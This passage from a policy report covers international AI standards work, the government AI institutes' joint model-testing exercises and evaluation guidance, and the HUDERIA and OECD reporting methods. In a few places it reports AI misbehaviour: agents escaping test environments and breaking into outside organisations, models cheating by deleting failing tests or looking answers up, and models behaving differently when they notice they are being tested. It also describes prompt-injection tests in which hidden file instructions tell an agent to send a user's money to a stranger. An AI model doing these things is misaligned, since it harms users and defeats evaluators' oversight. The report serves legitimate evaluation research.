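As CSIS points out, a government has to take part in an international body to counter anyone's influence there, but Kratsios's remarks suggest that the administration wants to reduce the role of such bodies altogether. The United States could have taken F.748.77 off the fast route with one declaration at a meeting, but the ITU approved it five months after the Action Plan appeared. Perhaps nobody in Washington was watching, or officials thought a voluntary document was not worth a quarrel. Blocking it would also have given other governments a reason to block American proposals. The United States behaves quite differently in SC 42, where Americans hold the chair and run the secretariat.

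Some in Western industry blame their own side. Arnaud Taddei, a security strategist at the American chipmaker Broadcom, chairs the ITU's study group on cybersecurity. He complained in Geneva that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, whereas his Chinese colleagues "have planned it, they have organized themselves". Chinese involvement does not seem to deter European participants. The French and Korean governments and the French defence company Thales joined Huawei and China Mobile in backing a new ITU group on verifying the identity of AI agents. F.748.44 matters little for sales within the EU because it carries no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

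A country with few delegates has a seat in the ITU that formally counts as much as China's. But the fast route favors governments that can read a technical draft within four weeks, and a small ministry may have only one or two people to cover every study group. Such a country might still welcome CAICT's system, since a free test designed elsewhere is better than no test. It has an interest in being able to add its own questions, for example in Swahili, and in not depending on one supplier. Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads Tanzania's ICT Commission, is developing a national model that local startups can build with either Chinese or American AI. Cameroon's IT agency is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe.

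### How far the charge of capture holds up

China has had success in some UN technical bodies. Capelouto reports that Chinese companies helped shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance, which many developing countries then adopted. In the ITU's AI work, a Huawei employee chairs Study Group 21, and the new group on embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines) has Chinese leadership and will next meet in Hangzhou.

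It is also normal for a country to lead projects in standards bodies. Singapore proposed an international document in SC 42 based on its own testing methods, and hardly anyone calls that capture. China led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving, and every major car-making power supported the result. Chinese officials publicize the number of AI projects they lead in ISO and IEC, but Europeans hold most of the convenors' posts in SC 42. CSIS judges that China's heavy investment in standards work has had mixed results.

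China's institutions are not always aligned either. In July 2026, another state institute, CESI, released an international version of its own benchmark suite in Shanghai, together with Huawei, Baidu, China Telecom and others. SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai* (2026) lists mutual recognition of test results between countries as one of the suite's aims, which is close to what CAICT wants for its system. A foreign government that wanted to adopt a Chinese test would therefore have more than one to choose from.

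Unlike a group seeking an ITU recommendation, Singapore still needs other countries to vote for its document at ISO. At the ITU, a group needs only to attend, write the draft and meet no objection. That makes the ITU easier to influence than ISO, but also easier for a single government to defend by objecting. The governments most worried about China apparently said nothing about F.748.44, so its record is not evidence of a captured body, which would pass texts over its members' objections.

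Capture could still happen later, through the testing system. ITU members can object to a recommendation, but the approval rules do not cover which questions CAICT includes in a test or how it weighs the answers. Foreign laboratories could check those choices only by helping to run the system. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* reports that participants in earlier talks on AI testing found existing ways of sharing information inadequate and wanted international organisations to avoid duplicating each other's work. At the 2026 summit, a workshop on testing frontier AI brought together a CAICT director and staff from the Korean and Japanese AI safety institutes. Both institutes already belong to a separate intergovernmental group that is developing its own testing methods without China.

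## Joint testing and shared guidance by government AI institutes

The Korean and Japanese institutes that sent staff to the ITU workshop belong to the Network, a group of ten government AI institutes and offices. The other members are from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. CAICT wants to build one testing system for other countries to use, whereas Network members have kept their own laboratories and tested models together, mainly to find out why their results differ.

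### The Network and its three exercises

Governments agreed to cooperate on AI safety science at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and their institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, in San Francisco on 21 November. Its mission statement (2024) described the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. The members also issued a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*.

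The American institute was the first chair, but its future was already in doubt. SIIA, an American software industry association, pointed out that week that the institute existed because of an executive order by President Biden, and Donald Trump had just won the election.

Members published the results of three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025.

| | Pilot | Multilingual exercise | Agent exercise |
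|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two models on fraud and data leaks, two on hacking |
| Test items | Three public benchmarks | 699 prompts in English, then translated | 156 tasks per language, plus 119 hacking tasks |
| Languages | 14, in one benchmark | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks |
| Graders | Automatic scoring | One AI judge and people | Two AI judges and people; automatic scoring for hacking |
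| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK, Japan |
| US took part | Yes | No | No |

All nine members other than the United States joined the multilingual exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), and the agent exercise, according to its *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The most likely reason for the American absence is the change of administration in Washington in January 2025. However, the hacking tests used code that the US institute had written.

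### One model, two scores

In a pilot in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta. Meta publishes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so anyone with enough computing power can run it. One of the benchmarks was GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and had it reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples. Yet the model scored 96.4% in the American test and 89.9% in Singapore's (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

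The teams exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap in scores to the limit on the length of the model's answers and to the way each program extracted the final answer. A model that reaches the limit halfway through its reasoning never gives an answer, and a program that expects "18" may reject "18 dollars". After the teams corrected the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so about 83 had counted against the model because of how Singapore ran the test.

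Scores also differed on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer, but this time the institutes had deliberately written different prompts. The score combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it gives. The model scored 73.3 with Britain's basic instructions and 77.5 with Singapore's, which added four examples. It scored 82.7 with the American instructions, which were more detailed and asked it to reason first. The British score is a better guide to what a casual user would get, while the American score is closer to the best the model can do.

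A shared protocol would close both gaps. For GSM8K, it only has to set a limit on output length and a format for answers, and no institute has much reason to object. For SQuAD, the members would have to choose one prompt, and the right choice depends on the purpose of the test.

Sharing a protocol too early can also hide errors. If all three institutes had used Singapore's original code, they would have agreed on a score of about 90% and had no reason to look for a fault. They found the fault because they had set up their tests separately. This is a good argument for running a test in several laboratories before standardizing a method.

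### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

The pilot's third benchmark covered fourteen languages. The model did much better in English than in languages with little training text, such as Yoruba and Swahili. Part of the gap may have come from the test, because the American team gave the model reasoning examples in English regardless of the question's language.

The multilingual exercise tested whether safeguards hold up outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes wrote 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). They then translated these into more than 6,000 prompts, though some languages got only part of the set. Singapore ran the tests on two models. A third model judged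 whether each response was safe and relevant, and people who spoke the language separately judged the same responses on the same criteria.

Human evaluators judged an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of them handled only about half acceptably. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, one by about 8% and the other by about 14%.

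The judge was less reliable than these averages might suggest. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones, though on less than 5% of responses in four of the ten languages. The most common disagreements were over responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful content anyway. In one case, a user with a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test, and the model gave practical advice with some cautions. The judge accepted this response, but the human grader thought the tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

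In Japanese, the judge's disagreement with people was larger than any gap the exercise found between English and another language, so an evaluator who relied on the judge alone could have compared the languages incorrectly. If every disagreement favored the model, one that handled 70% of prompts acceptably would appear to handle 89%.

Human grading was also imperfect. Most languages had only a few graders, and some graders changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The Canadian team graded the Cantonese responses. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so whether the model's help was harmful depended on which country's law the grader applied. The team had translated the prompts for readers in Hong Kong and judged the answers by the standards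 of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, partly because no institute from China took part.

### Agents that fail safely by accident

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the nine institutes' tests of agents, which are AI systems that can use tools such as email, a web browser or a bank account. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking.

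In Singapore's part, two models each attempted 156 tasks in nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, the request was innocent but risky, such as posting a list of messages when one contained a password. A safe agent would refuse the harmful request, ignore the hidden instruction and leave out the password.

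One model behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average and the other in 23%. Both rates were far below those for chat in the multilingual exercise, though the comparison is rough because the models and topics differed. The two judges' ratings differed from people's in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. One common disagreement arose when an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. People marked this as a failure, while some judges passed it because the agent had not finished.

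With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 40% has a standard error of about 4 points, so small gaps between languages are weak evidence of a real difference. Some gaps were also misleading. One model's pass rate on the sensitive-information tests was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. When the Canadian team read the records, they found that the agent passed more often because it was worse at using the tools in Farsi and often failed to carry out the hidden instruction, not because it was more careful. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

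The tools only imitated real services, which made the tests harmless but less realistic. One agent invented an identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while advising the user to run such simulations responsibly. It had apparently worked out that nothing was real, so its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour outside. More realistic tests are more dangerous. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* mentions that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has admitted that its agents escaped from test environments and broke into outside organisations.

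### How settings changed the hacking results

For the hacking tests, the British, Australian and EU teams ran two open models, which the report calls E and F. They used 40 professional-level tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from Intercode. In each task, the agent must find a hidden piece of text by solving a security puzzle. The teams gave each model ten attempts per task and changed one setting at a time.

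| Setting | What the teams changed | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Cybench or Intercode | The largest effect; Cybench was much harder |
| Temperature (randomness of the output) | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values; Model F barely changed |
| Token limit (how much text an attempt may use) | 2.5 million or 5 million tokens | Almost none |
| Instructions | Two alternative prompts | None they could detect |
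| Tools | Removed Python or the command line | None they could detect |
| Number of attempts | Up to ten | Uncertainty fell until about the fifth attempt |

The detailed results show that Model E did worse at high temperatures, but the summary of key findings and the UK institute's own summary both list Model F. The labels were probably swapped by mistake.

Repeating each task mattered more than most of the settings. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, so a single run could have gone either way on more than half of the benchmark. Results also depend on how a laboratory reports repeated attempts. An agent with a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, so one laboratory could correctly report 30% and another 97%. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep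 trying, and the lower one to a company that needs the agent to work the first time.

Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. The agents could still have solved those tasks another way, but the scores probably understate what they could do. For a safety institute, such errors matter more here than in a school maths test because they can make a dangerous agent look harmless.

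### From safety to measurement

In December 2025, members met in San Diego and changed the group's name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator. According to the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new focus reflects the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

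In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

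CAISI's stated reasons for taking part are quite different from the British ones, which concern public trust and adoption. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI says it aims to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and promises to advocate for US interests. Other governments also pursue their interests in standards bodies, usually without announcing it. But China is very unlikely to join while one member sees the group as a way to counter authoritarian influence.

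The new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay, because governments can agree on how to measure a model's skill at chemistry without agreeing that the skill is a problem. The members' work also changed. Their multilingual and agent exercises had tested whether models refuse harmful requests, while the guidance they wrote after the renaming mostly covers what models can do.

The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement that the Network published in February 2026. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, publish enough detail for others to repeat it, and choose settings that suit its purpose. They should also check the quality of their results, describe each evaluation separately, state their main findings plainly, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and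 cultures.

A separate list of five open questions covered the disagreements. Members had not settled whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. They were also unsure what evaluators should do first when money is short, how much to disclose, how flexible a standard report form should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it.

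### What the 2026 guidance asks of evaluators

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, *Best Practice*. *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not build. It covers automated evaluations, in which software or another language model grades the answers, and assumes that the evaluator will use an existing test.

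Suppose a health ministry hires a firm to find out which of three models gives nurses the most accurate answers about medicines. The firm first has to write down exactly what it wants to measure. "Medical knowledge" is too vague, because a model could answer questions about rare diseases well and still get doses wrong. The firm also has to state what the test leaves out, such as whether nurses can understand the answers.

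The ministry then looks for a suitable benchmark. It reads some of the questions, checks how many there are, and considers whether the models may have seen them in training. A benchmark on which all three models score 98% is useless for choosing between them. Scores from working nurses on the same questions would help it judge whether 80% is good.

Comparable scoring requires the firm to grade all three models by the same criteria, but the prompts may differ depending on the purpose. If the ministry will use one fixed prompt in every hospital, the firm should test each model with that prompt. If the ministry wants to know which model could do best after careful preparation, the firm should prepare each one separately. The guidance resolves the SQuAD disagreement from the pilot by requiring evaluators to state what their score measures, without choosing between 73.3 and 82.7.

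Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts and settings to draw out a model's abilities. Its main danger is that the evaluator fits the prompts to the particular questions, so the guidance recommends dividing a benchmark into three parts. The evaluator studies two to five questions closely to see how the model behaves, adjusts prompts and settings on 70 to 80% of the questions, and uses the last 20 to 30% only once, for the final score.

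This protection makes scores on a small benchmark less precise. GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions could be split into sets of 4, 146 and 48. If a model then gets 80% of the last 48 right, the standard error is about 5.8 percentage points, twice what it would be with all 198. Two models' scores would need to be far apart to show which model was better. The guidance says that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more, but it leaves the evaluator to decide when a benchmark is too small to split.

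Much of the advice on running and debugging a test deals with problems from the joint exercises. Evaluators should start with a small run, compare early scores with the developer's own, and investigate large differences, which would probably have exposed the fault in Singapore's maths test. They should check an AI judge against human graders on a sample of answers, read the records of failed attempts, and keep full logs. Models sometimes cheat, for example by searching for the answers online or deleting a software test that they cannot pass. They may also behave differently when they notice a test, and they may notice without saying so.

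The guidance relies heavily on NIST AI 800-2, the American draft on automated benchmark evaluations. It takes its three principles of test design from that draft: comparable results, realistic conditions and controlled costs. It also refers readers to the draft for more detail on most steps, and to British and Singaporean documents for some others. The United States missed two of the three exercises but still supplied much of the text. Büthe and Mattli would have expected this, since the United States already had a detailed draft. NIST AI 800-2 was still out for public comment when the Network cited it, so the other members had built on a text that the United States could change by itself.

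The guidance recommends both Inspect, the British testing software, and Moonshot, the Singaporean one, so no institute had to give up its own tools. The agreement therefore required little change from the institutes, but a private evaluator that follows the guidance may have to do several things it would otherwise skip to save money, such as paying people to check the AI judge.

### What it leaves out

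Red teaming is out of scope. A benchmark uses the same questions for every model, but attackers adapt to each model's responses, so two teams never run quite the same test. If a team fails to break a model's safeguards, the model may be robust, or the team may have lacked skill or time. Publishing successful attacks would let others repeat the test, but also misuse the model. According to AISI, Canada's institute has argued for openness about aims and methods while withholding dangerous data and details of jailbreaks. Sharing such details with a rival government would be even harder.

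The guidance also leaves out agents. They are harder to test, partly because a wrong file name or a broken connection can easily look like a lack of skill, as the hacking tests showed. Members have said that they will work on agents next, but the Network does not seem to have published guidance on them yet. Developers already sell agents widely, so the tests that the first guidance covers reflect less and less of how people use the latest models.

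Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps people do a task, such as planning a laboratory procedure, compared with an internet search. If 10% of people succeed with a search engine, a study needs about 200 people in each group to detect a rise to 20% with a model, by the usual statistical standards. Recruiting 400 people with the right background takes months, and the developer may have released a stronger model by the time the study ends. If the task is dangerous, the researchers also need a safe substitute for it.

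The guidance also omits propensity evaluations, which measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. A model that recognises a test can invalidate the results, since it may behave well only during the test. The guidance doesn't explain how to write a new test or how to use experts to grade specialised work.

The most important omission is how to interpret results. If a model answers 80% of a set of difficult virology questions correctly and working virologists average 40%, the developer needs more than the scores to decide whether to delay the model's release. It also needs a risk assessment and a criterion, as was the case with the hospital's software. The Network has no common pass mark, and its members have not even agreed that evaluators should use risk models.

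### Who uses the work

The Network took 20 months to go from the pilot to its first guidance, just over half the time SC 42 needed for ISO/IEC 42001. It could move faster because it has only ten members, most of them allies, and does not hold formal ballots. Its guidance has no legal force, but Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, calls the Network one of the most tangible results of the AI summits. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies.

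There are some signs that this work is being used. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, links to the report on the multilingual exercise in its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A citation is weak evidence that any company has changed its tests. Singapore has also taken its testing methods to SC 42, where they could become part of ISO/IEC 42119-8.

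Some members have made bilateral agreements. Canada and South Korea agreed in July 2026 that their institutes would exchange information on risks, tools and evaluations, hold regular consultations and support common standards for testing. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) mentions no promise by either institute to accept the other's test results. Such a promise would save developers from taking the same test twice.

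The United States and Britain have gone further. In April 2024 they agreed to develop safety tests together (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), and that December they both tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. NIST describes their tests as separate but complementary. Dividing the work lets them cover more risks in the short time before a release, but an error like Singapore's can go unnoticed if nobody repeats a test.

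The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that methods from a handful of countries do not always show how AI performs in other societies, and that many languages get too little attention. The Network has done better on this than most, since Kenya wrote some of the fraud tasks and graded the Kiswahili answers. But the Network has only one African member, Kenya, and none from Latin America.

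### Access to unreleased models

The pilot, the multilingual exercise and the hacking tests used models whose weights anyone can download. That was fine for research on methods, but a government worried about a dangerous model wants to test it before release, which requires the developer's cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, though Jackson notes that these are not legally binding. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements with CAISI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware.

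The British institute had also tested Anthropic's models before release. In September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access, the first time it had done so. American organisations had tested the model, according to ITPro, and the British institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that both companies might hold back their next models. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the Trump administration had told them to do so until American authorities judged the models secure.

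The administration dropped the request in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* described this as a softer American line on international AI safety work. In June, however, the United States had temporarily barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such unpredictability is itself a barrier to cooperation.

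The dispute was between two close allies that had helped to found the Network and had tested models together since 2024. The Network's guidance could not have prevented the dispute, because it covers how to test a model, not who may test it. The EU is in a stronger position than Britain because the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to general-purpose models in some circumstances, though only once they are on the European market. Most other members have neither that power nor Britain's record of working with the developers.

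Britain now wants to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for the most advanced AI, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan, who had just regained that access, told Bloomberg that he was confident Britain could test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

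## Impact assessment and company reporting: the Council of Europe and the OECD

The Network's guidance covers how to test a model, but a test score does not show whom an AI system could harm or how well its owner manages the risk. Outside the standards bodies, governments have agreed on common methods for assessing both. The Council of Europe has HUDERIA, a method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The G7 countries have a questionnaire for AI companies, which the OECD runs. Both are voluntary. The European Commission is also drafting a form that many public bodies in the EU will have to fill in before they use high-risk AI.

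### HUDERIA applied to welfare fraud

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal for HUDERIA. A Council of Europe committee adopted the method in November 2024, and the organisation's Committee of Ministers approved it three months later. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) describes four elements, followed by regular review. Organisations may reorder the elements or use only some of them.

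Suppose an agency pays housing benefit of €150 a week to each of 200,000 households, of which about 4,000 are cheating. It wants to use a model to pick 5,000 households a year for investigation. In trials, 2,000 of the households the model picks are cheating and 3,000 are innocent. The agency stops payments during each investigation, which takes six weeks.

The first element is a context-based risk analysis. The agency writes down what the system is for, what data it uses and whom it affects. It then looks for conditions in the system's setting, its design and the way staff will use it that make harm more likely. People who depend on benefits are already vulnerable. If inspectors used to investigate immigrants more often than others, the fraud records will contain more immigrants, and a model trained on them will learn to flag immigrants. Busy caseworkers may also trust the model too much.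 HUDERIA lists 17 areas of concern, such as privacy, equality and access to justice, to help the agency match these conditions to possible harms.

The agency then decides whether the system needs a fuller assessment and whether to build it at all, partly by checking whether an existing method would do the job better. Comparing the model with what the agency does now is fairer than comparing it with random inspections of 5,000 households, which would find only about 100 cheats and so make the model look impressive. Following up tip-offs might find nearly as many cheats as the model without anyone reading every household's bank records.

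The second element, stakeholder engagement, is optional. The agency works out who has a stake in the system, considers what its staff are likely to overlook, and chooses how to consult people. A tenants' group could explain that local landlords start eviction proceedings after a month of unpaid rent, which the agency would not learn from its own data.

In the third element, the agency judges each possible harm by four variables. Scale is how serious the harm is for those who suffer it. Scope is how many people it affects and for how long. Reversibility is how fully those people can be restored to their earlier situation. These three make up severity, and the fourth variable is probability.

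Scope also covers how a harm is spread between groups. Suppose 40,000 of the households are immigrants, and they make up 1,800 of the 3,000 that the model wrongly picks. Each year 4.5% of immigrant households would lose their benefit by mistake, compared with 0.75% of the others. HUDERIA's term for this proportion is the "level of exposure", and here it is six times as high for immigrants.

The agency might score each variable from 1 (least serious) to 4 (most serious) and multiply the scores:

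| Harm | Scale | Scope | Reversibility | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 innocent households go six weeks without benefit | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 24 |
| 30 of those households lose their homes | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Officials can read the bank records of all 200,000 households | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 32 |

Eviction ranks last because its probability score of 1 reflects the 1 in 100 chance that any one wrongly picked household loses its home. The chance that the system causes at least one eviction a year is close to 100%, which would score 4 and raise the product to 64, the highest of the three. HUDERIA defines probability as the likelihood that a given adverse impact will occur, which fits either reading.

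HUDERIA doesn't prescribe a formula. The agency may use numbers, a matrix or a rule, such as dealing first with any harm that is both grave and irreversible, which would put eviction at the top either way. Its only guidance is that the method may take account of both grave harms to a few people and minor harms to many. Two agencies could therefore follow HUDERIA in assessing the same system and start with different problems.

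The mitigation plan lists the agency's response to each harm, in order of preference: avoid it, reduce it, restore people to their earlier position, or compensate them. The agency could avoid the evictions by paying benefit until a caseworker has confirmed fraud. The 2,000 cheating households would then receive another €1.8 million a year, which the agency might never recover. That is €60,000 for each eviction avoided, not counting the benefit to the 3,000 innocent households that would no longer lose six weeks' money. HUDERIA gives priority to protecting human rights, but it sets no maximum price for doing so. If the agency rejects this option, it could shorten investigations, repay innocent households quickly and help evicted families find a home.

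The agency repeats the assessment when circumstances change, for example if rents rise or another department wants to use the model for child benefit.

Like the EU AI Act, HUDERIA focuses on harm to people rather than to an organisation's objectives. It also leaves more room than ISO's management standards for concluding that a system should not be built. But it sets no limit on acceptable risk, and an organisation can ignore the result without breaking any rule.

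### A binding treaty with an optional method

The Council of Europe also has a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Digital Watch's *Pre 2* (2025), a summary of a panel discussion with people who helped shape the treaty, describes it as the first binding international treaty on AI, which governments negotiated under time pressure between 2022 and 2024. One chapter sets a baseline for managing the risks and impacts of AI.

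A government can use HUDERIA to help meet that baseline, or choose another method. The Council of Europe stresses that HUDERIA has no legal effect, does not help interpret the convention and "is not a means for implementing" it. The accompanying lists of risk factors are neither best practice nor minimum standards. These disclaimers look like a precaution against what happened to the Codex limits on beef hormones. Governments could easily accept HUDERIA because they had made sure it could not bind them.

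An undated list from LexBlog names 16 signatories to the convention, and others may have signed since. Eleven are members of the Council of Europe, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other five are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States. Signing does not bind a country to the convention's terms. The convention enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members.

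The treaty took less time to write than the method. Work that led to HUDERIA began in 2019, and the Committee of Ministers approved the first set of supporting materials in February 2026. When the Council of Europe published the combined text that April, it had yet to issue guidance on stakeholder engagement and the division of responsibilities. This counts against the idea that governments settle methods faster than rules. A usable method takes longer to write because it needs more detail than a general convention.

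Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA methodology for risk and impact assessment* reports that an academy and an online platform for applying the method opened in June 2025. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Introduces HUDERIA for AI Risk and Impact Assessments* mentions pilots that would inform an update in early 2026. The Council of Europe does not seem to have published the pilot results, so there is no public evidence on whether two teams assessing the same system would agree, or whether an assessment has led anyone to change a system.

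### What companies tell the OECD

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023. By December its ministers had adopted a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, with 11 actions such as identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and labelling AI-generated content. The G7 then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether organisations that chose to follow the code were doing so, according to the British government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a questionnaire, and the OECD opened it to all eligible organisations in February 2025.

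*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, examines the first round of reporting. The questionnaire's 39 questions, in seven sections, covered how a company identifies risks, manages them and protects its systems, what it publishes, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it marks AI content, what safety research it funds, and how it tries to benefit society. The OECD publishes the answers. To take part, an organisation must be based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (a related intergovernmental group) or a country that has adopted the OECD's AI recommendation, which excludes companies based in China.

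Nobody audits the answers that organisations give under the Hiroshima AI reporting framework. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation must attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge and must report at least every 12 months. The OECD lists participating organisations but says that this is not an endorsement or certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

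Twenty-four organisations had reported by late November 2025. Nine were Japanese and seven American, and 18 had at least 250 employees. Hersey (2025) reports in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first 20.

The reports were hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues found that they ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one mostly described models. Eight wrote as developers and six as users of AI, while the rest took some other approach. Companies told the OECD that they hadn't known which approach to take. When asked how it tests for risks, a developer might describe attacks on its own model, while a telephone company might describe trying out a chatbot it had bought. Even if both answers were honest and complete, a reader couldn't tell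 from them which company tests more thoroughly.

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), an OECD analysis of the first 20 reports, also showed wide variation. Hersey attributes this partly to the unstructured questions, and notes that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Some of what they reported under a voluntary code was therefore probably a response to a binding law.

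The OECD released a second version in May 2026. Several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers, so a reader can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one does it (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026, *Inside AI risk management*). The form is also simpler, to attract smaller firms.

The rounds have continued, but growth has been slow. Twenty-five organisations reported in 2025, and the total was still 25 on 4 May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page from the civil society group CAIDP. More than 50 had pledged to use the new version when it came out, but only 31 reports arrived between June and September. The pledge list included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Google and Anthropic were not on it, though either may have reported anyway. The OECD had asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but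 now gives a cut-off of 15 January 2027.

Tick boxes have made some answers easier to count than they were in the first version. In *Governing agentic AI*, Russo and Choi (2026) found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use AI agents. Of these, 20 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach, and one of the eight was a firm with fewer than ten employees. But a ticked box can mean a team of testers or a two-page memo, and readers have to check the written answer to find out which.

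### The Article 27 template

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. The requirement applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Systems that run critical infrastructure are exempt. The benefits agency would probably be covered, because its system can lead to the loss of a benefit.

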